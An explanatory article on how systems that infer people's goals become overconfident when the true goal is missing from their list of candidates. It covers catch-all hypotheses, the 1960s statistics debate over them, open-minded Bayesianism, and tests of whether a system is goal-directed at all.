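# Catch-all goals and default behaviour in systems that infer what people want

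## How a system infers a goal, and why a closed list makes it overconfident

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to bring about by watching what they do. Computer scientists mostly call it goal recognition, or plan recognition when they also infer the steps in between. Robots that hand parts to a worker rely on it, as do driverless cars that must predict which exit the car in front will take. The goal can be a place, such as one of those exits. It can also be a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a higher number the more the person wants it, or a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

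A system that infers goals usually compares a set of candidate goals, called its hypothesis space, and favours the one that best explains a person's behaviour. This works well as long as the person's real goal is in the set. If it is missing, the system can become almost certain of a goal that the person does not have. Leaving out the real goal is a form of what statisticians call model misspecification. Statisticians, roboticists and researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want) have proposed several ways to allow for unlisted goals.

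### Bayes' rule over a list of goals

The system starts with a probability for each goal before it has seen anything, the prior. For each goal it then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the person had that goal, the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(behaviour)

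The last term, P(behaviour), is the sum of likelihood times prior over every goal on the list. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) writes this division as a single normalising constant, α, which is easy to treat as a formality.

The likelihood needs a theory of how people act. Perfect rationality is too strict, since one wrong turn would rule a goal out for good. Most researchers use the noisily rational model instead, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

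P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action under the goal)

The value measures how well an action serves the goal, for instance by how much closer it brings the person to a destination. The exponential turns values into positive weights, and each action's probability is its share of the total weight. β sets how closely behaviour follows the goal. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. When β is very large, the person almost always picks the best action, according to *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). For a sequence of actions, the system multiplies the probabilities together or, equivalently, updates after each action and uses the result as the next prior.

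In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this calculation as an account of how people infer one another's goals, and tested it on volunteers who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. Their opening example is a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand the onlooker didn't know about. To handle such cases, they widened the hypothesis space to include goals that change midway and goals with stops along the route. They also noted that the method needs strong priors over the goals people might have.

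The same rule applies when the hypotheses are reward functions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the posterior over reward functions as likelihood times prior, divided by the total probability of the demonstrations. Even an infinite space of reward functions can omit something the person cares about. If every candidate scores a route only on length and smoothness, the system can't infer that the person is keeping clear of a dog, however much evidence it gets.

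### Five moves that fit neither goal

Suppose a person makes five moves, choosing each time among four options. The system's list contains two goals, A and B, each with a prior of 0.5. Under goal A, the noisily rational model gives the best move a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. These values follow if the best move is worth one unit more than the rest and β is about 1.95. The prediction is sharper under goal B, with 0.88 for the best move and 0.04 for each of the others. All five moves the person makes are poor for both goals.

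The likelihood of the five moves is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, under A and 0.04⁵, or about 0.0000001, under B. The likelihood under A is about 98 times larger, and because the priors are equal, A's posterior is 99%.

Someone picking moves at random would make each of these moves with probability 0.25, and all five with probability about 0.00098, which is 98 times A's likelihood. That is a factor of 2.5 per move, the same factor by which A beats B. A is therefore a very poor explanation of the moves, but the system still gives it a probability of 99%.

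P(behaviour) is about 0.000005 here, far below what random choice would give, which is a sign that something is wrong with the whole list. Dividing by P(behaviour) removes that sign, because the posterior only compares the listed goals with each other and doesn't show whether they all fit badly. If A had instead given each observed move a probability of 0.7 and B had given it 0.28, the ratio would still be 2.5 per move and A would still finish at 99%, this time with good reason. More evidence doesn't fix the problem. After ten moves like the original ones, A stands at 99.99%, although the moves are more than 9,500 times as likely under random choice as under A.

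This is the trouble with a closed list, a hypothesis space that the system treats as certain to contain the true goal. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) produced this problem in an experiment. WoRD is a goal recogniser that learns from recorded trajectories how agents move toward a given place, then estimates how well each candidate place explains the path so far. The simulated world was ten metres square, with two goals on the far side of a round obstacle. In each of 200 episodes, Anschel and Keren deleted the agent's true goal from the list, leaving only the other goal and two places well off the path, so every available answer was wrong. They then measured how much probability each recogniser put on the goal it rated most likely at the end.

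| Recogniser | Mean probability on the favourite (always wrong) | Episodes with 0.9 or more on it |
|---|---|---|
| OWR, a filter for each goal with a hand-written model of motion | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simple rule based on distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |

Much as the five moves would suggest, Anschel and Keren attribute OWR's result to its nearly all-or-nothing likelihoods and to renormalising them over whatever candidates remain. They present WoRD as moving toward uncertainty when the true goal is absent, but it does so only in part. An even split over three candidates would give each 0.33, and WoRD still gives a wrong one 0.80, so a planner that acts at 0.75 would get little protection. WoRD's less extreme likelihoods slow the growth of false certainty, but it also normalises over a list that doesn't include "none of these". The test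 uses a toy world, and the two researchers warn that its effect sizes do not carry over to their larger tests.

Making the list longer, the obvious remedy, can make the system less accurate and more confident in wrong goals. When Anschel and Keren added six irrelevant places to a list that included the true goal, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. In 30% of cases it gave a wrong goal a probability of 0.92 or more, which it had never done with the shorter list.

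### Unsure which goal, and unsure whether any

A driver halfway round a roundabout could still take any of several exits. A system inferring the driver's goal should spread its belief over the exits that remain possible and wait. Some systems fail to do even this. On recordings of real roundabouts, a neural-network classifier in Anschel and Keren's comparison gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 0.92 at 48% of the moments tested, compared with 14% for WoRD. However, the true exit was on the list throughout, and the uncertainty ends when the driver turns off.

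Such a posterior can't represent doubt about whether any listed goal is right. It is flat when the listed goals explain the behaviour about equally well or equally badly, and peaked when one explains it much better than the others. So a rule such as "ask the person whenever no goal has reached 90%" helps with the driver on the roundabout but not with the five moves, where A passed 90% on the third move.

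Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method could reject every goal on its list, because it accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it agreed with the observations. Their 2010 paper gives an example where this goes wrong. An agent crosses an 11 by 11 grid toward one of six possible goals, on a path that is not a shortest route to any of them. The 2009 method would rule out all six, including the one the agent reaches. The probabilistic method that replaced it ranks them, favouring three goals early on, then two, and finally the correct one. The newer method is plainly better in this case, but it gives no warning when none of the listed goals fits, because it returns a ranking however badly they all fit.

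The wandering agent shows a problem with any safeguard of this kind. Behaviour that fits no listed goal may mean that the true goal is missing from the list, or that the person is pursuing a listed goal in a way the model of behaviour does not predict. The noisily rational model allows for random slips but, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, not for people who systematically depart from the best plan.

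### The closed list in goal recognition today

Much recent work addresses that second problem. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but this person likes to go north first, through a park. When the person sets off due east, a recogniser that expects only efficient behaviour finds the grocery and the workplace equally likely. One that has learned the habit picks the workplace. GRAIL learns a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, from demonstrations of each goal, then compares the observed moves with what each policy would have done. In a small grid world based on this example, its three versions identified the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40% of the path. A method that assumed efficient behaviour scored between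 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

GRAIL still uses a closed list of goals. It scores each goal by the negative mean squared error between the policy's actions and the observed ones, and returns the goal with the highest score, even if all the errors are enormous. Unlike a posterior, the raw errors show how bad the fit is, but GRAIL uses them only to choose a goal. Elhadad and colleagues name the closed list as the framework's first limitation, though they call a closed, known set of goals the standard formulation in much of the literature. They write that handling goals outside the set would take additional tools for novelty detection, goal discovery, or generating new hypotheses as the system runs.

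Researchers who use language models to infer goals have made the same assumption. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of planning problems, such as stacking blocks or routing trucks, along with some of the agent's actions and a list of possible goals. They define the task so that the true goal is on the list. In the prompt, they instruct the model to give each goal a score between 0 and 1 so that the scores add up to one, which has the same effect as dividing each score by the total.

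Some models made much better use of additional evidence than others. As the share of visible actions rose from 10% to 100%, accuracy rose from 67% to 97% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 47% to 79% for GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model. The older GPT-4o started at 44%, fell to 32% when 30% of the actions were visible, and reached only 45% when all were visible. From the models' written explanations, Gusmão and colleagues concluded that all four models were overconfident when few actions were visible.

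Gusmão and colleagues report two odd cases that bear on the closed list. The visible actions often seemed to break the rules of the problem because the actions between them were hidden. In one such problem, GPT-OSS judged that it could not infer the goal and gave every candidate the same score. Because the scores must sum to one, this is the only way to express that nothing makes sense, and it looks identical to judging all the goals equally plausible. In another problem, Qwen 3.5, a smaller model from Alibaba, chose a goal that was not on the list. The researchers counted this as a failure, which it was on their task because the true goal was always listed. The study therefore doesn't test whether a language model would notice a missing goal or propose a sensible one of its own.

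Other work from 2026 makes the assumption in its definitions. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) assumes that exactly one goal in the set of hypotheses is correct and that the recogniser does not know which. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) starts from a finite set of candidates, each a network of tasks. Anschel and Keren also call the assumption standard. Their network takes a goal's coordinates as input and could evaluate a new place without retraining, so they see detecting new candidates as the remaining obstacle.

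The convention is reasonable for benchmarks, which need a right answer. If the true goal is always on the list, the experimenter can mark each response right or wrong. Some lists are also nearly complete in practice, such as the exits of a roundabout. The convention becomes risky when somebody moves a method from the benchmark to a home or workplace, where nobody can list everything a person might want.

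### Three forms of safeguard

One safeguard is to add a catch-all to the list, the hypothesis that the true goal is none of those named. To take part in Bayes' rule it needs a prior and a likelihood. The likelihood is awkward, because "something else" makes no definite prediction, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether it can have one. Random choice is a simple stand-in. In the five-move example, a catch-all that gives each move 0.25 changes the outcome completely:

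| Hypothesis | Closed list | Catch-all with prior 0.10 | Catch-all with prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 99% | 4% | 34% |
| Goal B | 1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Catch-all | absent | 96% | 66% |

The result depends on the prior, but not strongly. Even a catch-all that starts at 0.5% ends up about as probable as A. A catch-all also has little effect when the list already contains the person's goal. Suppose the person makes the best move for A five times, and each move has a probability of 0.7 under A. A catch-all with a prior of 10% then drops to about 0.1%, and the system goes ahead with A almost as it would without the catch-all.

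A random-choice catch-all can miss a true goal that is not on the list but lies in roughly the same direction as A. Suppose A gives each observed move a probability of 0.3, which is only a little better than chance. After five moves, A is at 92% and the catch-all at 8%, even with the prior of 0.10. The catch-all reveals a missing goal only when the listed goals predict the moves worse than random choice does, or not much better.

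A test of fit can give the same warning without adding a hypothesis. The system checks how well its best goal explains the behaviour in absolute terms, before the division removes that information. In the example, it might compare A's average of 0.1 per move with the 0.25 of random choice and conclude that A fails the test. Roboticists have built such tests into robot arms. A test needs no prior for "something else", but somebody has to choose the threshold, and a strict one would cause the same false alarms as Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method.

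A 96% probability on the catch-all goal means only that the system's list has probably failed. The catch-all has no value function, so a planner cannot work out which action serves it, and the system needs a default. A default action is what the system does whenever no listed goal is credible, such as handing back control, asking the person, or doing nothing. A default objective is an aim the system can pursue without knowing the goal, such as keeping the person's options open. The choice depends on the setting. Doing nothing is reasonable for a robot arm holding a cup over a table but dangerous for a car in the middle of a roundabout.

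## The dispute in statistics over an undefined "other" hypothesis

Random choice was only a stand-in for the catch-all in the five-move example, since a person with an unlisted goal doesn't move at random. In the early 1960s, statisticians discussing how scientists should weigh hypotheses against data were already arguing over whether a hypothesis of "something else" can give the data any probability.

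### Barnard against Savage and Lindley

*G.A. Barnard*, a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, reproduces the main exchange, which comes from a discussion published in 1962. L. J. Savage held that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. George Barnard preferred to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods alone. Posterior probabilities, unlike likelihoods, must add up to 1, and Barnard objected that they can do so only if the list contains every hypothesis that might explain the data. He did not believe that anyone could write such a list. Once a statistician allows for a hypothesis nobody has thought of, the divisor in Bayes' rule is unknown, and probability loses its advantage over likelihood.

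Savage replied that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague. But he thought that this hypothesis was usually very improbable, and that the method would work for anyone who could believe that in good faith. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might not have one, because it might turn straight into vapour or behave like glass. A scientist can still calculate a posterior over the possible melting points, given that one exists, without a prior or a likelihood for "no melting point".

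Barnard returned to the likelihood, asking what the probability is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". "We do not know," he answered. Because "something else" is not a well-defined hypothesis, it doesn't give a probability for the data.

Dennis Lindley, who took Savage's side, called the objection a red herring. He said that a posterior gives the probability of each hypothesis among those suggested so far, and that if somebody has a new idea tomorrow, the statistician adds it. Maurice Bartlett thought this was inconsistent, because the new idea would have a prior of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley answered that he kept back a probability ε for other hypotheses and stated his results conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1. He said the choice of that letter, which mathematicians use for small quantities, "has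 an emotional significance".

Barnard and Lindley then argued about how a conditional probability can be used. Barnard imagined testing two pennies, each against a different list of alternatives, and getting a probability of one third that the penny is fair each time. He saw no reason to act the same way in both cases, since the two lists might omit different possibilities. Lindley said that one third means the same thing in both cases and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that you would do so only if you knew the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is cancelled if the condition is false. Barnard agreed that one could make such a bet, but said it was not what they were aiming at.

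On Lindley's reading, the 99% for goal A is correct, because it means that if the person wants either A or B, they almost certainly want A. The problem comes when a system acts on that figure. A conditional bet is cancelled if the true goal is not on the list, but a robot that has started helping with A cannot undo what it has done. Savage's proviso is also weaker than it sounds, because "something else" must still be improbable after the evidence, and even the catch-all that started at 0.5% caught up with A. Whether it remains improbable depends on the likelihood that Savage conceded was vague.

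Barnard's own remedy of comparing likelihoods also has problems. Error Statistics notes that the comparison can favour one of two hypotheses even when there is no good evidence for either, as it does when A beats B by 98 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 10 or 800 also doesn't represent the same strength of evidence in every problem. Barnard later gave up the Likelihood Principle, the thesis that the likelihoods of the hypotheses contain all the information the data provide about them.

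### How far the answer depends on the missing likelihood

Suppose the person in the five-move example has ten moves to choose from each time, not four. The six extra moves are so bad for both goals that they have practically no probability under A or B, and the person never makes one. A and B therefore predict the observed moves as well as before, but the catch-all's probability for each move falls from 0.25 to 0.10. With the same prior of 0.10, the catch-all now ends at about 18% instead of 96%, and A is again the most probable, at 81%.

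| What "something else" means | Probability of each observed move | Catch-all after five moves | Goal A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 20 moves | 0.05 | 0.7% | 98% |
| Random choice among 10 moves | 0.10 | 18% | 81% |
| Random choice among 4 moves | 0.25 | 96% | 4% |
| These exact moves were bound to happen | 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A system that stops to ask once the catch-all's probability passes 50% would stop if four moves were available but continue if ten were, even though it had observed the same behaviour from the same person. A is 98 times as probable as B in every row.

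The words "something else" allow the last row, even though it may look like a trick. Michael Lew, commenting on Error Statistics, gave the example of a bent coin that lands in some particular order of heads and tails over ten tosses. The hypothesis that this exact order was preordained gives the data a probability of 1. Lew would happily set that hypothesis's prior to zero, though he expected others to object. The catch-all's likelihood can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 until somebody decides how to divide its weight among random choice, preordained sequences and all the unlisted goals.

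### Shimony's catch-all

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony took up the idea in 1970 in an account of scientific inference that he called tempered personalism. In this account, probabilities are scientists' personal degrees of belief, but they must be tempered by open-mindedness. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021), the account's central idea is that scientists start from a limited set of "seriously proposed" hypotheses, rather than the widest possible set, and the set grows as people propose more. The catch-all is the hypothesis that every seriously proposed hypothesis is false.

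Savage had been willing to give "something else" a small, rough probability, but Shimony suggested giving it no number. His approach depends heavily on what counts as "seriously proposed". In a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, Shimony reports Teller's objection that the original essay never fully explained the phrase, so nobody could tell how restrictive the condition was.

John Earman, another philosopher of science, later described how such a set grows. New theories are "shaved off" from the catch-all, which holds the probability reserved for theories that nobody has yet thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Before the discovery, the possibility that the disease was causing a patient's symptoms was part of the catch-all. Afterwards it is a separate hypothesis, and the catch-all is smaller. Earman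 feared that each wave of new theories would receive a smaller share of the reserved probability, until a new theory would start with very little.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) formalises these ideas mathematically. It treats a hypothesis as a probability function, which gives a probability to every possible body of evidence, or as a set of such functions. The catch-all is the set of all probability functions that no listed hypothesis covers. In the five-move example, it would contain random choice, the preordained sequence and a function for every goal that the designer forgot. Random choice is a convenient stand-in for the catch-all but a poor definition of it, because it is only one member of an enormous set.

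Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all a prior τ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a likelihood x for the evidence E, and they leave both without a value. Each listed hypothesis H keeps the prior that it would have on a closed list, multiplied by 1 − τ. Its posterior is:

P(H | E) = (1 − τ) × P(H | list) × P(E | H) ÷ [(1 − τ) × P(E | list) + τ × x]

Nobody can evaluate this, because τ and x are unknown. But they enter the posterior of every listed hypothesis in the same way, so they cancel in the ratio of any two of these posteriors. The reasoner can still work out how many times more probable one listed hypothesis is than another.

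Their running example is a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. Either the kitchen is careful and each dish has a 1% chance of infection, or it is careless and each has a 20% chance. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 0.0000000001 for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. With equal priors, a careless kitchen is now about 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, and practically certain if these are the only two possibilities. But five positives would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever was in the food.

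On a closed list, the new hypothesis of contaminated strips has a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. In the open-minded version, the hypothesis was in the catch-all from the beginning, so the inspector can divide τ into a prior for contaminated strips and a remainder for everything still unlisted. She then works out what the five tests imply for the new hypothesis, as if it had been on the list when she ordered. If all three listed hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, and she doesn't need to order another dish.

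The ratio between the two older hypotheses stays at 3.2 million to 1. This follows from the second update rule that Wenmackers and Romeijn add to Bayes' rule, under which a new hypothesis gets a share of the probability and the probabilities of all the old ones shrink by the same factor. The rule also answers Bartlett, because the new hypothesis's prior was an unmeasured part of τ, not zero.

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed the rule as a general norm called Reverse Bayesianism. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024), a survey, shows that philosophers are divided over it. For example, someone might receive a wrapped book and think it equally likely to be a novel or a collection of poems. She then realises that poems can be in verse or in prose. If she spreads her belief evenly over the three kinds of book, the probability that it contains poems rises from one half to two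 thirds, which violates the rule. A defender would reply that noticing a distinction among poems is no evidence that the book contains poems.

Wenmackers and Romeijn offer three versions, which differ in what the reasoner can state about absolute probabilities. The "vocal" version keeps τ and x in every formula, so the inspector can write down the absolute probability of a careless kitchen, but only as an expression that leaves those two values unspecified. The "silent" version drops the catch-all from the calculations and makes every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses. The inspector can then give a careless kitchen a numerical probability, provided that she adds "if it is one of these". But when a new hypothesis turns up, a silent reasoner may choose any posterior for it, and Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that the old evidence then has no clear role. They therefore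 prefer a hybrid that is silent except when a new hypothesis arrives, when it becomes vocal.

None of the three gives the reasoner a number for how probable a hypothesis is outright. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation to leave room for new theories, which grants Barnard much of what he asked for. Their model also doesn't determine when to look for a new hypothesis, though a very low likelihood under every hypothesis on the list will often prompt the search, as it did for the inspector.

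### Whether an open-minded reasoner finds the truth

If a Bayesian's closed list of hypotheses includes the true one with a prior above zero, then with probability 1 the Bayesian's forecasts come to match the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded reasoner has the same guarantee once somebody formulates the true hypothesis. They looked mainly at forecasts of the next outcome.

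The guarantee holds if the number of new hypotheses is limited, because the list eventually stops changing and the old theorem applies. It can fail if false hypotheses keep arriving forever, which is easy to arrange in the silent version. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the reasoner already has the correct hypothesis. Somebody repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the reasoner gives each one a posterior of, say, 15%. Each time, the forecast for tails is at least 15%, when it should be 10%.

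Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the hybrid version can fail even if τ has a definite value, which limits the total prior available to new hypotheses and so forces their priors to dwindle. People propose new hypotheses after seeing the data, so a new hypothesis can fit the past perfectly. If the coin is fair, the true hypothesis gives 20 particular tosses a probability of about one in a million, while a hypothesis tailored to those tosses gives them a probability of 1. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the tailored hypothesis ends up about a thousand times as probable as the true one, and its forecast for toss 21 can be badly wrong. Further tosses will discredit it, but by then someone may have proposed another. In the simplest case they consider, the forecasts can stay off course indefinitely if the wait before each new hypothesis is just one toss longer than the last. On this analysis,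 the danger is that new theories get too much probability, whereas Earman had feared that they would get too little.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair is a "forward-looking" reasoner that does not count earlier data for or against a new hypothesis. The reasoner treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted those data exactly as well as the reasoner itself did, so the hypothesis's posterior on arrival equals its prior. That prior must still come from a limited supply of probability. They prove that, under these two restrictions, forecasts of the next outcome converge on the truth once someone has formulated the true hypothesis. They conjecture that the same holds for forecasts about the whole future but have no proof.

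The food inspector example shows the drawback of this approach. Open-minded Bayesianism was attractive because five positive tests could count in favour of contaminated strips as soon as she thought of them. A forward-looking inspector has to ignore those tests. If she gives contaminated strips a probability of one third when she first thinks of them, she needs about three more positive dishes to raise it to 98%. That is a small burden in a restaurant, but a larger one where evidence is scarce or each further observation carries a risk. The repair also needs the catch-all to have a definite prior, because an indefinite one puts no limit on how much probability new hypotheses can receive. Shimony, Wenmackers and Romeijn all declined to give it a number. All these results also assume that somebody eventually formulates the truth, so they guarantee nothing for a system whose list of hypotheses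 never grows.

### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

Most philosophers who have written about the catch-all treat it as a defective hypothesis, but De Canson argues that they are wrong. She quotes Wesley Salmon, who in 1990 wrote of its "utter intractability", and Richard Bradley, who asked on what basis we could give it a probability when we know nothing about the prospects we are unaware of. As she reconstructs their reasoning, we don't know the catch-all's content, so we can't tell how it relates to the evidence and therefore can't rationally assign it a probability. Many have concluded that Bayesians should give up the orthodox theory's fixed space of everything possible and define probabilities only over the possibilities a person has in mind.

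De Canson argues that someone can know something about a hypothesis without knowing what it says. The person with the wrapped book has never heard of short stories, but she may know that the giver loves experimental literature. She then has good reason to think that the book is neither a novel nor poetry, even though she can't name what it is. Similarly, physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors abandoned have reason to expect that nobody has formulated the right theory yet.

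She also doubts that not knowing what the catch-all contains makes it different from other hypotheses. Someone with no training in physics who is told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and something else will understand the first two no better than the third. Being unable to list every instance doesn't set the catch-all apart either, since nobody can list every novel. Many ordinary hypotheses are also hard to assign a probability to, and excluding them all would rule out most Bayesian work.

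The orthodox theory already includes the catch-all, so modellers don't have to add it in case a new idea turns up. Anyone who can consider whether it will rain can also consider whether it won't, and "neither a novel nor poems" is the same sort of proposition as "no rain". When the book's owner learns about short stories, her "other" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poems" splits into verse and prose. De Canson calls this the refinement view, on which becoming aware of a new possibility means learning to tell apart things one had lumped together.

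Her examples are convincing about the prior. A designer whose records show that one user in ten wanted something not on the list has a sound basis for starting the catch-all at 10%. The examples are less helpful with Barnard's question, which was about the probability of particular data. If the book's owner knows that a friend has odd tastes, he or she can infer that "other" is likely, but not how probable "other" makes a blue cover or a weight of 400 grams. Similarly, the designer can't tell from the 10% whether an unlisted goal gives each move a probability of 0.25 or 0.10. Recordings of those earlier users might settle this, if they show how often people with unlisted goals made moves that were poor for every listed goal. The likelihood would then be an estimate from data, subject to the usual errors, and its accuracy would also depend on how closely future unlisted goals resemble past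 ones.

De Canson's defence also assumes a reasoner who accepts that the list may be incomplete. She considers someone who is convinced that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems, and who therefore has no "other" to split. She argues that this is a case of an older problem, that the orthodox theory expects people to grasp every logical relation perfectly, and she does not try to solve it. A system with a closed list is in the same position until its designer gives "something else" a prior above zero.

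## A test of whether a system has a goal at all

A catch-all hypothesis has no likelihood until someone specifies what it predicts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) avoided this problem in *Agents and Devices* by choosing an alternative specific enough to make predictions. To test whether a system has a goal at all, they compared a list of goals with the hypothesis that the system merely reacts to its immediate input.

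The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its physical workings and explaining it by beliefs and desires, as if it were a rational agent. An observer can try either explanation on anything, but one often works better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. For the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a mechanical description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

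### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a device by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. Each class is a mixture, which averages the predictions of many specific hypotheses according to their weights:

P(actions | device) = sum over devices d of weight(d) × P(actions | d)

P(actions | agent) = sum over goals g of weight(g) × P(actions | g)

The weights within each mixture add up to 1. Both mixtures have a prior of ½, which cancels out of Bayes' rule:

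P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) ÷ [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of square and four possible last moves make 24 situations, and a device is a rule for what to do in each. The observer doesn't know the rule but can learn it. When a situation first comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the probability of left in that situation rises to 2/5, then to 3/6 if it goes left again.

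An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It makes a best move toward that balloon with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks among the other moves at random. This model is similar to the noisily rational model but simpler. Since ε is unknown, Orseau and colleagues average over its possible values. The probability of a best move therefore starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 if the agent's first move is a best move.

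In the five-move example, this model of an agent gives the moves a probability of 1/1,458 under either A or B, because every move was poor for both. If the person responded the same way to the same situation each time, the device mixture gives the moves a probability of 1/56, and "device" ends at 96%. If the five moves came in five different situations, the device mixture has nothing to learn from, so it gives them a probability of 1/1,024, the same as random choice, and "device" ends at only 59%. The device hypothesis does well when a simple rule can capture the behaviour.

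### Six trajectories in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested six trajectories, with these results:

| What the triangle did | Probability of device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Moved along the walls, turning whenever it faced one | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 0.00 | 1.00 |
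| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Made 100 random moves | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The values of 1.00 are rounded. The odds in favour of "agent" are about 940 to 1 for the direct run to the magenta balloon and nearly 100,000 to 1 for the roundabout trip to the blue one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is so hard to reach that reaching it at all outweighs the detours as evidence.

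The first two rows show the mistakes that the device hypothesis prevents. A recogniser that lists only the four balloons as possible goals would have to explain the circles by one of them, even though the agent mixture predicts the circles worse than random choice does. An observer might also say that the triangle following the walls "wants to avoid walls", but the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the same moves without a purpose. A household robot could use a similar hypothesis when someone paces up and down during a phone call. Without it, the robot might conclude that the person wants whatever is at the end of the room.

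### Why two classes are still a closed list

Orseau and colleagues state that their combined mixture assumes every trajectory comes from an agent or a device, "and nothing else". For the random trajectory, pure random choice makes the 100 moves about 20 times as probable as the device mixture does, and about 240 times as probable as the agent mixture does. Both explanations are poor, but the device still receives a probability of 92% because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If random choice were a third hypothesis with a prior of 10%, its posterior probability would be about 81%.

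"Device" is a defensible answer for that trajectory, because a system that moves at random has no goal. The triangle that changed balloons is a more serious case. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the trajectory was about a trillion times as probable under the device mixture as under the agent mixture. They then let agents switch goals, an idea they took from Baker and colleagues, and their method classified the same moves as "agent" with near certainty. It had first classified purposeful behaviour as "device" because no agent on the list behaved that way. A triangle heading for an unmarked corner might be misclassified for the same reason, though Orseau and colleagues didn't test one. A high probability of "device" therefore shows only that a simple rule predicts the system's behaviour better than the listed goals do, and the system may still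 have a goal.

In theory, the list of devices could include every rule that a computer can follow. Orseau and colleagues describe such a version, in which a rule that takes n bits to write down has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Some device would then fit any computable behaviour. But nobody can compute this weighted mixture of rules in full, and it would include programs that work out the best route to a balloon and follow it. An agent would then count as a device with a somewhat longer description, so "device" would no longer mean "without a goal".

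Penalising slow programs reduces this overlap but creates the opposite problem. A device is penalised for computation that the agent mixture can do as planning without penalty, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving complicated goals less weight. They accept that the answer depends on such choices, and call the posterior a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

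### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between two classes with a score. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The same comparison showed the problem with goal A in the five-move example.

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a utility function, which is another name for a reward function. For each level of success that a system could achieve, they construct the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. For a single decision, these are the policies of the noisily rational model, one for each value of β. They then find the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour and subtract the score of random choice:

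MEG = highest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [ln P(action | β) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

MacDermott and colleagues add up the score over every decision the system makes. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's choice, assuming it wants cheese, has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. When the goal is unknown, they take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

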